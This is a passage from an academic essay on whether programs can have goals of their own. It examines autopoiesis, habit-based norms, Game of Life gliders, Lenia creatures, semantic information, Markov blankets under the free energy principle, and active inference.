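An engineer could supply the missing threat by deleting the program whenever the queue exceeds 500 jobs. The program would then depend on meeting its target, but only because someone had attached a penalty from outside. Suppose instead that the program rents its own machines with the money its customers pay. If the queue grew too long, the customers would leave and the program could no longer pay for the machines it runs on. The threat would then come from the program's own activity. An autonomy theorist could reply that money and electricity are resources, like food, whereas closure requires the program to rebuild its constraints, such as its code and sensors. That reply is consistent, but this program is closer to an organism than the original objection suggested.

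Human beings pose the opposite problem, because they sometimes pursue goals that destroy them. A hunger striker acts against the body's needs for a political cause. If norms came only from survival, the hunger strike would be a malfunction, yet the striker is clearly acting on a goal of their own.

One could reply that the sacrifice preserves a larger organisation, such as a family or a nation. This does not cover every case, since a hunger striker may want to bring an institution down. López-Díaz and Gershenson also warn that memory and coordinated planning do not make a society an agent. The society would have to show closure at its own scale.

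A better reply is that self-production explains how a being comes to have norms but does not determine all its later goals, so a living person can adopt a cause that has nothing to do with staying alive. But if people can own goals that their survival does not depend on, then the fact that the server program's continued existence does not depend on the queue is not enough to show that the goal isn't its own. The autonomy theorist has to say that the program lacks an underlying self-maintaining organisation that could adopt a goal, and then has to explain how a goal whose pursuit ends a person's metabolism still gets its status as a norm from that metabolism.

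### Norms grounded in habits

Another answer avoids this difficulty by looking for self-maintenance in behaviour. A habit lasts because people practise it, and it fades when they stop. The conditions that keep a habit going can therefore conflict with those that keep the body alive, as smoking shows. On this view, an action can succeed or fail relative to a way of life that it helps to sustain, and a person may protect that way of life even if doing so kills them. López-Díaz and Gershenson report a related proposal by Julian Kiverstein and colleagues, in which one process's activity helps maintain the sensory conditions that another process needs. If the processes support each other in this way, they can form a unity that maintains itself and could also break down.

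Simple habits are easy to program. Suppose a program moves a marker across a grid to its goal by route A or route B, always taking the open route with the greater strength. After each trip, it multiplies both strengths by 0.9, then adds 0.1 to the strength of the route it used. Route A starts at 0.6 and route B at 0.5, so the program uses A, which makes A stronger still. After many trips, A is close to 1 and B is close to zero. If a wall then blocks A for ten trips, A falls to about 0.35 while B rises to about 0.65. When the wall disappears, the program is still running but keeps using B, so it has lost its old habit.

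Few people would say that this program cares about route A. A single self-reinforcing loop is not enough, just as a flame is too simple to be an organism. A more plausible candidate would have many habits that depend on one another. For example, going to bed early makes a person's morning runs possible, and the runs make it easier to sleep. This requirement doesn't involve metabolism, so a program could in principle meet it. Theorists who use habits to explain why people make sacrifices therefore can't exclude software simply because it has no metabolism.

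They could still object that the programmer's rule, not the habit, strengthens and weakens the routes. But a cell does not produce the laws of chemistry that make its membrane form and decay. They therefore need a way to separate the constraints that a system must produce from the laws that it doesn't have to. In a cell, the membrane is such a constraint, and the laws of chemistry are given. In the route program, the instruction that multiplies by 0.9 could be either a part that the program fails to maintain or a law of the habits' environment, and we cannot tell which from the code alone.

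## Can a pattern inside a program keep itself in existence?

In a cellular automaton, we can easily separate what a system must produce from the laws it depends on. The update rule is the law, and no pattern in the grid can change it. A pattern lasts only as long as applying the rule to the cells keeps recreating it. The rule also doesn't involve energy, so cellular automata are a good place to test whether self-maintenance requires it.

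### How a glider survives

At one stage of its cycle, a glider in the Game of Life has five live cells in a three-by-three square: one in the middle of the top row, one at the right of the middle row, and three filling the bottom row. At the next step, two of them die because each has only one live neighbour, and a live cell needs two or three to survive. Two dead cells come alive because each has exactly three live neighbours.

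The surroundings can interrupt this. Suppose another cell is live two squares below the middle of the bottom row. The dead cell between them now has four live neighbours instead of three, so it stays dead, while the cells to its left and right come alive. The result is not a glider, because it has six live cells and a glider always has five. But a live cell two squares above the top of the glider does no harm, because it has no live neighbours, so it dies, and it causes no births.

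The cognitive scientist Randall Beer has long used the glider as a simple model of autopoiesis, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory that a living system is a network of processes that produces itself. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, sets out the glider's network in full. A process is one application of the rule to a cell and its eight neighbours. It creates a live cell, removes one, keeps a cell alive or keeps it dead, and the result helps determine which processes happen next. Keeping cells dead matters too, so the glider in this analysis consists of its five live cells and the 17 dead cells that touch them.

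At the glider's edge, some neighbouring cells belong to the surroundings and could be in any state. Beer and colleagues allow for every possible state and find 352 processes with 5,912 links between them. Of these, 32 concern cells that the glider leaves behind as it moves. The other 320 form a closed network, which gives the glider a form of organisational closure without any chemistry.

### Limits that follow from the rule

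The network contains 16 sets of processes, one for each configuration a glider can have (two shapes, each in four orientations and two mirror images). The links between the sets show which surroundings turn one configuration into another. These surroundings fall into six classes, some of which leave the glider on course while others change its direction. All other surroundings destroy it. Beer had earlier found the same classes by brute force, trying all 16.8 million patterns of the 24 cells immediately around the glider. More than 99 per cent of the patterns destroyed it.

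To derive the glider's limits of viability, Beer and colleagues add a second ring of 32 cells. A moving glider takes over some of the first ring, and the next states of those cells depend partly on the second. The glider and both rings make up 78 cells, which can be arranged in 2⁷⁸ ways:

| What the 78 cells contain | Number of arrangements |
|---|---|
| A glider that will survive the next step | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
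| A glider that will perish at the next step | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| No glider at the centre | 3.0 × 10²³ |

A glider therefore survives another step in only about one in 800 of the arrangements that contain one. Most of these arrangements are crowded with live cells, so this figure is not a glider's chance of survival in an ordinary run, and a glider in an otherwise empty grid lasts forever.

In most models of artificial life, the researcher sets the limits of viability, for example by declaring a simulated cell dead when some chemical runs low. An engineer who deletes a server program when its queue gets too long does the same. The glider's limits, however, follow from the rule and the glider's own organisation. Beer and colleagues believe they are the first to derive such limits for any individual that emerges from simpler parts.

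They point out that a glider's limits still depend on a choice about what counts as survival. They count a glider as destroyed as soon as anything disrupts its organisation. The limits would be different if a glider that broke up and immediately re-formed also counted as surviving.

The glider also does nothing to stay within its limits. On Di Paolo's account of adaptivity, an organism distinguishes changes that bring it closer to its limits from changes that take it further away, and responds accordingly. But the glider is not sensitive to the second ring, which can help decide whether it is about to perish. Beer and colleagues add that a system can behave adaptively without sensing its limits directly, provided it can sense something that reliably goes with them.

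### Searching for patterns that survive obstacles

Patterns in Lenia, a continuous cellular automaton created by Bert Chan, come closer to adaptive behaviour. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1. At every step it takes a weighted average of the values around it, and a growth function G turns this average into an increase or a decrease:

new value = old value + step size × G(weighted average)

with the result cut off at 0 and 1. Some rules and starting patterns produce compact moving shapes, which researchers call creatures. The early ones, which people found largely by hand, often died when they hit an obstacle.

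Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, automated the search for sturdier patterns. They fixed one part of the rule so that obstacles destroy anything that enters them. The search could change the starting pattern and the 132 numbers that define the rest of the rule.

The search began with 40 random settings. It then repeatedly picked a target position, usually a little further than any pattern had reached, and took the stored setting whose pattern had come closest. Gradient descent adjusted this setting so that its pattern would reach the target as a compact disc after 50 steps. The more distant targets lay among randomly placed obstacles, which patterns had to get past intact.

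Ten runs of the search produced 1,600 settings, of which 486 gave stable moving patterns. Of those, 261 survived at least 95 per cent of the 2,000-step obstacle tests. Hamon and colleagues call these patterns sensorimotor agents, because they form their own bodies, maintain them and cope with obstacles. A random search with the same number of simulations tried 117,000 settings and found 30 stable moving patterns, 20 of which passed the obstacle tests. The new method's main advantage was therefore finding many more moving patterns. The share that passed was no higher than in the random search, although the new method's patterns moved faster among obstacles.

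The best patterns also survived conditions that the search had not included, such as noise and changes of scale, though fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them. The patterns have no sensors, so an obstacle affects a pattern only by deforming it, and the pattern may change direction as it regains its shape. When Hamon and colleagues erased part of one pattern with no obstacle nearby, it regrew and turned in the same way.

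The researchers chose the targets, just as an engineer chose the server program's queue length, but nothing in the finished Lenia pattern represents a target position. The server program, by contrast, stores its target and compares the queue with it. The researchers' targets influenced which rules the search kept, much as natural selection influences which mechanisms an animal inherits.

### Hiding part of the grid

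Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, tested whether Lenia creatures respond to missing information. They took four creatures from Chan's catalogue and hid regions of the grid from them. A cell whose neighbourhood overlapped a hidden region averaged only the part outside that region. They started each creature in 360 different directions in each of ten layouts, and each run lasted up to 2,000 steps.

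Three of the four tended to turn away from hidden regions or travel along their edges, although nobody had designed or selected them to do so. The fourth died when it encountered one. Cool and colleagues call this avoidance of hidden regions agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown.

To explain it, they placed a small hidden patch at each point of each creature's body in turn. The creature generally turned away from the side the patch was on. It made large turns only when it became badly distorted and took a long time to recover. The points where a patch caused large turns were next to points where a patch killed the creature or left it unable to regain its shape.

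Their explanation is that the dynamics restore a creature's shape but not its direction. Lenia's rule treats all directions alike, so a creature that recovers facing a new direction is as stable as before. In the creature that avoided hidden regions best, the points that cause turning lie ahead of the points where damage is fatal, so it has time to turn. In the creature that died, damage to most of the front is fatal. Both maintain themselves in open space, so a pattern can be self-maintaining without being good at avoiding danger.

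"Fear of the unknown" probably overstates the result, however, because hiding a region also directly affects the creature's growth. Suppose a quarter of a cell's neighbourhood is empty and the rest has an average value of 0.2. The overall average is 0.15, but hiding the empty quarter raises it to 0.2, which may be enough to make the cell grow instead of shrink. Because a cell in Lenia gets its information from the same average that determines its growth, the experiment can't separate a response to missing information from the direct effect of changing the average.

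### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a general test of whether a system's information matters to its survival. They define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs in order to go on existing. The researcher first chooses the system, its environment, a period of time and a probability distribution over starting states. The test then compares what happens from the actual starting states with what happens when each system is put into a randomly drawn environment, which destroys any correlation between the two:

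value of information = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

where V is viability, the degree to which the system still exists at the end.

If someone moves rocks to different fields, about as many will crumble within a year as before, so a rock's information about its field has almost no value. Birds that remember where they hid food will often starve if someone moves them to a different part of the forest, so their information has a high value.

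Partial scrambling shows how much of the information matters for survival. In one simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows exactly where, which takes 2.32 bits. It can reach food in any of the three middle places immediately, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in between. That takes 1.37 bits, and the other 0.95 bits make no difference. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the more semantic information a physical system has, the more of an autonomous agent it is.

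They focus on physical systems but say that much of the method works for any dynamical system, so we can try it on gliders. Some surroundings are fatal to one of the glider's two shapes but not to the other. Suppose an experimenter starts half the gliders in each shape and gives each glider surroundings that only its own shape survives. All the gliders survive the next step. If the experimenter first shuffles the surroundings among the gliders, only half survive.

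By this test, a glider's shape carries one bit of semantic information. But the experimenter created the correlation, and the gliders did nothing to acquire it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use a separate measure, observed semantic information, for what a system acquires from its environment over time. Acquiring information this way is closer to what we would expect of an agent.

### Why a crashed program scores perfectly

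The test needs a way to measure viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative Shannon entropy:

V = −H(X)

where X is the system's state at the end. A living bacterium's atoms must be in one of a tiny fraction of their possible arrangements. If its state is very uncertain, it is probably not in that fraction, so low entropy is necessary for survival. Entropy also has well-understood links to heat and work, which let them compare the benefit of information with the cost of acquiring it.

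In software, this measure can rank failure above success. A crashed program that is certain to be stuck in one particular state has zero entropy, so its viability is 0 bits, the highest possible. A working program that is equally likely to be in any of eight states has a viability of −3 bits.

A defender could reply that only the difference scrambling makes matters. If a program is stuck whatever its environment, scrambling changes nothing, so its information correctly gets a value of zero. This reply works for a program that has already crashed, but not for one that uses information to avoid crashing.

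Suppose a program has to open one of two files and has a correct record of which one is damaged. With the record, it always opens the good file and ends up in one of the eight working states, so its viability is −3 bits. If we scramble the record, the program opens the damaged file half the time and freezes. Half the probability is then on the frozen state, so the program's final state has an entropy of 2.5 bits and its viability is −2.5 bits. The value of the information is −3 − (−2.5) = −0.5 bits, so the record counts as harmful under this measure even though it keeps the program from freezing.

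In the five-place simulation, Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid this by giving death a high entropy, as it has for a bacterium, whose molecules disperse when it dies. But a program's failure states can be few and orderly. Once every cell in a Game of Life grid is dead, the grid has only one possible state. A Lenia creature can fail either by fading to a blank grid or by growing without limit.

### Choosing another measure of viability

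Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy without being in a viable state, and they discuss other measures of viability. The most natural is the probability that the system is in a viable state. In the example with the two files, that probability is 1 with the record and ½ without it, so the information has a value of ½, which is much more sensible.

The difficulty is that someone has to list the viable states. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that this would be extremely hard for a bacterium. Beer and colleagues have done it for a glider. An engineer could supply the list for an ordinary program, but then "viable" may just mean "doing what the engineer wants". A program that fills a log with error messages is still running, and the rule that drives it doesn't determine whether it has survived.

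Another option is to measure how far the system is from equilibrium, but many open physical systems have no equilibrium to compare with. A program that has a small chance of freezing at every step and never restarts does have a formal counterpart to equilibrium, the frozen state, because it will certainly freeze eventually. But the usual measure of distance from that state is infinite for every program that has any chance of still running, so it doesn't distinguish a program that is almost certain to survive from one that is almost certain to fail.

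Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function. They argue that this is less arbitrary than choosing a goal for the system, because almost any goal requires the system to keep existing. They also suggest that scientists may be able to derive viability from the dynamics of the system and its environment. The glider supports this suggestion, although someone must still decide whether a glider that breaks up and re-forms has survived.

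### Does anything have to run out?

Many theorists would still deny that these patterns maintain themselves in the relevant sense, because no energy flows through them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe an autonomous agent as a system far from equilibrium that actively maintains its own existence. Cool and colleagues discuss Francis Heylighen's similar restriction of goals to systems far from equilibrium. Without this restriction, a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl would count as pursuing a goal.

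Particle Lenia, a variant in which separate particles replace cells, shows why the restriction is attractive. The particles move so as to reduce a quantity called "energy", which depends only on their positions. In *Exploring the Adaptive Behaviors of Particle Lenia*, Horibe, Suzuki and colleagues (2023) let 200 particles settle and then stretched the pattern to twice its width. The total "energy" jumped and then fell, ending at nearly the same value in all 100 trials. The pattern recovers, but in much the same way as the ball, by moving to a state of lower "energy".

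A glider is less like the ball because it never settles, and it would be gone if the two new cells failed to appear at the next step. A moving Lenia creature also has to grow at the front as fast as it disappears at the back. These patterns therefore replace their parts, unlike a ball or a rock.

However, these patterns use nothing that can run out. Creating a live cell uses up nothing, so a glider alone in an empty grid goes on forever, unlike a bacterium, which would starve in pure water. Hamon and colleagues suggest adding a need for food or energy to Lenia, or a fixed total of matter. Flow Lenia, a later version, already conserves matter, and different kinds of pattern can compete for it.

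If scarcity of this kind is enough, then the glider lacked only a limited resource, which a program can represent as a number, and self-maintenance would not require physical energy. Someone who thinks scarcity is not enough has to explain why physical energy matters if a simulated creature can starve without it.

Another objection is that the observer decides which cells count as a pattern. The rule treats every cell in the grid alike, and the 17 dead cells in Beer's glider are no different from any other dead cells. The laws of chemistry also apply equally to a bacterium and the water around it, but the bacterium has a membrane made of different molecules from the water. A glider has no such material boundary, so the only basis for calling it an individual is how its processes depend on one another.

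## Do the assumptions of the free energy principle hold for software?

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have developed since the mid-2000s, defines a thing as whatever a Markov blanket separates from its surroundings. This boundary need not be material. According to the principle, the inside of such a thing will look as if it held beliefs about the outside. The derivation starts from physics, and each step adds an assumption that a program may not satisfy. The principle therefore may not apply to programs, even though its equations include nothing about cells or metabolism.

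### From noise to beliefs

The derivation in Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, has five steps. The first describes the thing and its surroundings together as a list of numbers x that change continuously:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

The flow f gives the direction and speed in which the state tends to change, and ω is random noise, whose strength is Γ.

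The second step assumes a steady state, in which the probability density p(x) stays the same although x itself keeps moving. The surprisal of a state is −ln p(x), so improbable states have a high surprisal. Leaving out a correction term, the flow is then

f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇[−ln p(x)]

where ∇ is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. The Γ part moves the system towards more probable states, which offsets the spreading caused by the noise. The Q part carries it around among equally probable states and breaks detailed balance. For example, a single number with flow −x and Γ = 1 settles into a bell curve around zero. Its surprisal is x²/2 plus a constant, so the gradient is x, and multiplying by −Γ gives the flow −x again. Here Q is zero, because a single number has no room to circulate.

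The third step divides x into external states η, sensory states s, active states a and internal states μ. External states do not directly influence internal or active states, and internal states do not directly influence external or sensory states. In a cell, for instance, the sensory states belong to its surface and the active states to the protein filaments underneath.

The fourth step is the Markov blanket condition. If b stands for the sensory and active states together, then

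p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

so anyone who knows the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside.

In the last step, Friston and colleagues match internal states to external states across the blanket. Each sensory state has a most probable internal state and a probability distribution over external states, which they define as the belief q that the internal state encodes. Suppose that when a cell's receptors have activity s, the sugar outside averages 2s and the most likely level of a chemical inside is 5s. A chemical level of 10 then corresponds to s = 2 and an average sugar level of 4, so an observer can treat the chemical as an estimate of the sugar.

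Because q is the correct distribution by definition, its variational free energy equals the surprisal of the thing's own states. The flow that moves internal and active states towards more probable values therefore also reduces variational free energy, and in this sense the thing behaves as if it were making inferences.

### Checking a program against the assumptions

A bit changes from 0 to 1 without passing through 0.5, so it has no rate of change and its surprisal has no gradient. Lenia, a cellular automaton, comes closer to meeting the principle's assumptions because its cells change in small steps, but it normally has no noise. Γ, the strength of the noise, is then zero, so the term that moves the system towards probable states disappears.

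Part of the derivation still works in discrete time. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) defines the division into internal, blanket and external states for separate time steps, and the blanket condition requires only probabilities. The last step of the derivation is harder to adapt because it uses gradients. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), which is written for engineers, still keeps the physical starting point, assuming a continuous flow with Gaussian noise, a steady state and a blanket.

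Many programs also lack a useful steady state. The grid-world planner stops at its goal, so in its only steady state nothing happens. An LLM-driven agent whose transcript keeps growing has no steady state. A program with a fixed amount of memory does have one if its environment follows fixed probabilities and has finitely many states, but that steady state may be irrelevant to any actual run. For example, a 64-bit counter that ticks a billion times a second takes about 585 years to return to its starting value. All its values are equally probable in the steady state, but a year-long run reaches less than 0.2 per cent of them.

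Even when a steady state exists, it can be hard to examine. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) considers a simulation of chemical spots that grow and divide, in which the steady-state density would be a function of about two million variables.

Whether a program has the required division into four sets depends on how it is written. Suppose the planner can detect walls only by calling a function that returns the neighbouring squares, and can move its marker only by issuing a command. The function's result is then a sensory state and the command is an active state. But on an ordinary computer, one part of a program can often read data that belongs to another. If the planner looks up the walls in the simulation's data, external states influence internal states directly, even if the planner makes the same moves.

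### The copied bit

A program can be perfectly divided into inside, blanket and outside and still fail the blanket condition. Suppose an outside bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a program copies it to a sensor, copies the sensor's value to memory, then resets the sensor to 0. The program takes no actions, so the sensor is the whole blanket.

| Moment | Sensor | Memory | Information shared by memory and outside bit, given the present sensor |
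|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Sensor copies outside bit | same as outside | 0 | 0 bits |
| Memory copies sensor | same as outside | same as outside | 0 bits |
| Sensor resets | 0 | same as outside | 1 bit |

After the reset, the sensor reads 0 in every case, so it carries no information about the outside bit. The memory still matches that bit, although neither ever influenced the other directly. Given the sensor's current reading, the memory and the outside bit share one bit of mutual information, but the blanket condition requires zero.

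Memory and world remain dependent given the sensor even when the program runs repeatedly. Suppose it repeats the three operations forever and the outside bit flips very rarely, so that a steady state exists. At a random moment, the sensor reads 0 two-thirds of the time, and in a quarter of those cases the outside bit is 1. The memory almost always indicates whether the outside bit is 0 or 1, so memory and world share about 0.54 bits given the sensor.

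The condition fails because the program's memory contains something it no longer senses. It also fails for a planner that keeps a wall in memory after the wall goes out of view. One could restore the condition by counting the memory as part of the blanket, but then nothing is left inside to hold a belief. The choice is similar for an LLM-driven agent. If its whole transcript counts as a sensory state, the blanket may well hold, but little remains inside except the model's fixed weights.

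### The same failure in physical systems

The blanket condition can also fail in the continuous systems that the principle was meant to describe. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) prove that the blanket condition neither implies nor follows from the restrictions on direct influence. Their counterexamples are linear systems with Gaussian noise, which are among the simplest systems the theory covers.

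They also found a problem with the last step. The equations in Friston's original argument imply at most that the difference between the belief q and the correct distribution has zero slope in certain directions, and a difference can have zero slope without being zero. The 2022 derivation avoids this problem by defining q as the correct distribution. Biehl and colleagues had already pointed out that this kind of definition makes the claim trivially true. The definition also means that the belief can be wrong only when noise pushes the internal state away from its most probable value.

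Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined how often the assumptions hold in linear systems whose parts influence one another weakly. With one sensory and one active variable, the leading term in the dependence that remains between inside and outside is proportional to

(effect of s on η) × (effect of s on μ) + (effect of a on η) × (effect of a on μ)

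A blanket variable that influences both sides therefore usually breaks the condition, unless the terms happen to cancel. The condition approximately holds in a one-way loop with weak influences, where the world affects the sensors, the sensors affect the inside, the inside affects the actions and the actions affect the world. Stronger influences in this loop generally break it.

The version of the derivation that Aguilera and colleagues examine also requires Q to have no terms linking the four sets of states. In their systems, this means the influences between the sets must be symmetrical, which is unusual for anything that senses and acts. They also found that internal and external states can match, as with the chemical and the sugar, without a blanket. In a linear system, many other variables could provide such a match.

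A later test, *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022), is closer to software because it uses binary variables. It studies networks of six switches, each set to +1 or −1. At each step one switch updates, with probabilities that depend on the switches connected to it. Inside switches are not directly connected to outside switches. Because the network is small, its steady state can be calculated exactly, and the paper does this for 10,000 random sets of connections.

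When the influences were equally strong in both directions, the network satisfied detailed balance and had a perfect blanket. The steady-state probability is then proportional to exp(−E). Because E is the sum of one term for the inside and blanket and another for the outside and blanket, the probability splits into two factors, as the condition requires. When the influences were unequal, the inside and outside shared information even given the blanket, and they tended to share more the further the network was from detailed balance. A robot that patrols four rooms in a fixed order is also far from detailed balance, so one can't assume it has a blanket just because its parts are sparsely connected.

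The same paper also tested a system without noise, made of two linked sets of chaotic equations. Earlier work had found a blanket in this system by approximating its steady state with a bell curve, but the system itself did not have a blanket.

### Two replies to the critics

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accept that restricting direct influences does not guarantee a blanket, and they derive what else it takes. If the steady state is a bell curve, and Q has no terms linking the external and sensory states to the active and internal ones, then a linear system with the required division has a blanket exactly when

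Q(η, s) × H(s, μ) = 0

Here Q(η, s) describes how external and sensory states circulate together, and H(s, μ) describes how sensory and internal states depend on each other when everything else is known. In a large system where most interactions are local, both are mostly zeros, so Heins and Da Costa expect their product to be zero with high probability.

This defence is reasonable for systems spread out in space. It might help with cellular automata, where each cell reads only nearby cells, although their rules are not the equations that Heins and Da Costa analyse. It helps much less with an ordinary program, in which one line of code can connect any two variables. Aguilera and colleagues call the appeal to large systems speculation, but their examples have only six variables, so those examples do not refute it. Heins also co-authored the six-switch study. Both sides accept that blankets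 can fail to exist, so they disagree mostly about how common blankets are in large systems.

The other reply concerns averages. The principle connects variational free energy to the average flow over all the histories that could have led to the present blanket state. Aguilera and colleagues object that this average leaves out a system's own history, which is crucial for predicting what it will do. A similar problem arises with the copied bit. After the reset, the sensor always reads 0, and the memory and the outside bit each average ½. These averages are correct, but they don't show that the memory matches the outside bit in every run.

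Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept the critics' results as accurate but deny that these results undermine the principle. On their reading, the principle was never meant to imply that a system's average state follows the average flow. They attribute the confusion to misleading notation in an earlier paper. They add that the principle does not settle whether systems really minimise variational free energy or whether we can merely describe them that way. This makes the principle easier to defend but less informative about agency. An average over possible histories may not support a claim about what a program did in one particular run.

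### Conditioning on the whole history

In the copied-bit example, knowing everything the sensor has ever read restores the blanket, because that history includes the value the sensor held before the reset. This value determines both the memory and the outside bit, so neither gives any further information about the other.

Friston and colleagues prove a general version for their equations without assuming a steady state. Given the starting state and the blanket's whole path through time, the internal and external paths are independent. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) explains that a known blanket path acts like a known outside force on two separate systems. It adds that systems with this structure do not generally have a blanket in their steady state, so some of the principle's supporters now agree with its critics on this point.

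The same reasoning works for discrete programs. If a program updates its internal variables using only internal and blanket variables, its starting state and the blanket's history determine everything inside, apart from any internal random choices. But no blanket variable may combine information from both sides. Suppose a blanket bit records whether a new random bit inside differs from a new random bit outside. The blanket bit and either random bit then determine the other. Keeping sensory and active states separate prevents this. In the Game of Life, a closed wall of cells two layers thick would separate them, because nothing outside directly affects the inner layer and nothing inside directly affects the outer one.

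This version of the principle therefore covers a lot of software, including programs whose memory keeps growing. However, any module with well-defined inputs and outputs can have such a blanket. A program that reads the clock and prints the date has a sensory state, an active state and an internal state. Beck and Ramstead write that a blanket indicates a possible division into two interacting subsystems, "and nothing else".

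One formulation of the free energy principle defines an object's type by the statistics of its Markov blanket. A planner that searches a map and a lookup table that returns the same moves would then be the same type of object in a given environment. This definition may help predict how they affect their surroundings, but it ignores whether they evaluate alternatives, which some theories of agency require.

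### When the agent moves

A wall of fixed cells does not work as a blanket for a glider, because the glider eventually runs into it. Abram Demski raised a general form of this problem in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. A comment under the post restates his argument, which is that we cannot know which variables will form an agent's blanket at each step without already assuming where the agent will be. The copied bit shows that a blanket can fail because information persists over time, while Demski's problem arises because the blanket moves from one set of variables to another.

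Demski later marked the post as no longer endorsed, pointing to a reply in the comments. The commenter who restated the argument considered it basically correct but still thought agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets. On this view, the definition is incomplete rather than wrong, because it lacks a way to specify where the agent is.

Beck and Ramstead offer a possible solution, an algorithm that labels each element of a system as inside, boundary or surroundings and lets the labels change over time. It correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, a chaotic system and a simulated cell. The fuse resembles the glider because the flame moves through material that stays in place.

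A method like this might track a glider, but that would need a separate test. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* notes that earlier studies of lifelike patterns in cellular automata, including Beer's, did not test whether the inside and outside are independent given a blanket. Since the algorithm also picks out a flame, finding a moving blanket would not show that a glider is an agent.

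### A principle that covers everything

If the free energy principle did apply to every program, it would cover a planner, a thermostat and a program that prints the date. Critics argue that a principle true of everything explains nothing in particular. Friston and colleagues accept part of the critics' premise, calling the principle "(almost) tautological" and saying that, as a mathematical statement, it cannot be falsified.

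The critics' point is clearest for specific claims based on the principle, such as the claim that organisms learn a model of their surroundings in order to minimise variational free energy. The principle would also cover a very simple organism in perfectly uniform surroundings, which would have no use for such a model. The claim about learning must therefore rest on further assumptions, which might be false.

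The word "prediction" raises a similar problem. A thermostat can be said to predict a constant temperature and switch on the heating to make the prediction come true. But an engineer would find it easier to think about feedback when working out what happens if the switch sticks, or if two thermostats must both call for heat before the boiler starts. The word also hides an important difference between revising a prediction that turns out to be wrong, as a weather forecaster does, and changing the world to match it, as a thermostat does when it heats a room.

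Supporters reply that the principle is valuable because it is general. Friston and colleagues compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which physicists can use to calculate a thrown ball's path only after they supply the details. Similarly, a researcher can combine the free energy principle with a model of a particular system, then test that model and possibly find it wrong. Supporters also argue that a general vocabulary for beliefs and goals is useful when nobody knows how future AI systems will work.

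This is a fair defence of the principle as a framework. But a program's code already supplies the details needed to calculate its behaviour, so the principle would be useful here only if it made some of that behaviour easier to predict or understand.

Some supporters of the principle also separate it from active inference, which adds beliefs about the future and a rule for choosing actions. They regard active inference as a theory of agency that the principle inspired but does not prove. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) also finds no prior need to appeal to the principle. Biehl and colleagues note that their objections do not apply to approaches that start by assuming an agent that minimises variational free energy.

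A supporter of the free energy principle can accept that it may not apply in a simulated world whose laws differ from those of physics, for instance because distant parts interact directly, or in a formal game such as chess. This is reasonable for chess because the pieces move in discrete steps without noise, the game ends, and both players see the whole board, so the only hidden external states are in the opponent. A theory of agency for worlds like these would have to start from each world's own rules.

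But this makes the principle's scope depend on details that seem to have little to do with agency. Suppose a programmer adds a teleporter that connects two distant squares of the planner's board. Interactions on the board are no longer local. The planner needs one more connection on its map, but it still finds the shortest route the same way. If it was an agent before, adding the teleporter does not seem to change that.

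## Is a program that runs active inference the kind of agent the principle describes?

A programmer can write the ideas of the free energy principle into a program, even if the principle does not apply to the program automatically. Active inference is a family of algorithms that do this. They store beliefs and preferences as explicit probabilities and choose actions by calculating a quantity called expected free energy. It is less clear whether this calculation follows from the principle, and whether performing it on an ordinary computer is enough for agency.

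### Scoring a choice

An active inference program usually works on a POMDP, a decision problem in which it cannot fully observe the state. Instead of rewards, the program has a preferred probability for each observation. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) treats these preferences as prior beliefs, so giving a program the goal of winning means having its model assign winning a high probability in advance.

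At each step, the program updates its beliefs about the hidden state by minimising variational free energy. It then considers the sequences of actions it could take, predicts what it would observe after each, and gives each a score:

G = −(expected log-preference) − (expected information gain)

G is the expected free energy, and lower is better. The log-preference is the natural logarithm of an observation's preferred probability. The information gain is how much the observation is expected to reduce the program's uncertainty about the hidden state.

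Suppose the program can play one of two slot machines, and its preferences are 0.8 for winning and 0.2 for losing. Machine A wins 60 per cent of the time, and the program's model specifies this rate. Machine B wins either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, and the model gives each rate a probability of 0.5.

For A, the expected log-preference is 0.6 ln 0.8 + 0.4 ln 0.2 = −0.78. The program learns nothing from playing A, so A's score is 0.78. B wins half the time on average, so its expected log-preference is 0.5 ln 0.8 + 0.5 ln 0.2 = −0.92. But a result from B provides 0.37 nats of information about which kind of machine B is. B's score is therefore 0.92 − 0.37 = 0.55, lower than A's, so the program plays B although A wins more often.

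The preferences also determine how many wins the program will give up for information. If they assign probability p to winning, B's lower chance of winning reduces B's value by 0.1 × ln[p/(1 − p)]. At p = 0.8 this is 0.14, much less than the 0.37 that B gains from information. The program chooses A only when p exceeds about 0.975.

### One play or many

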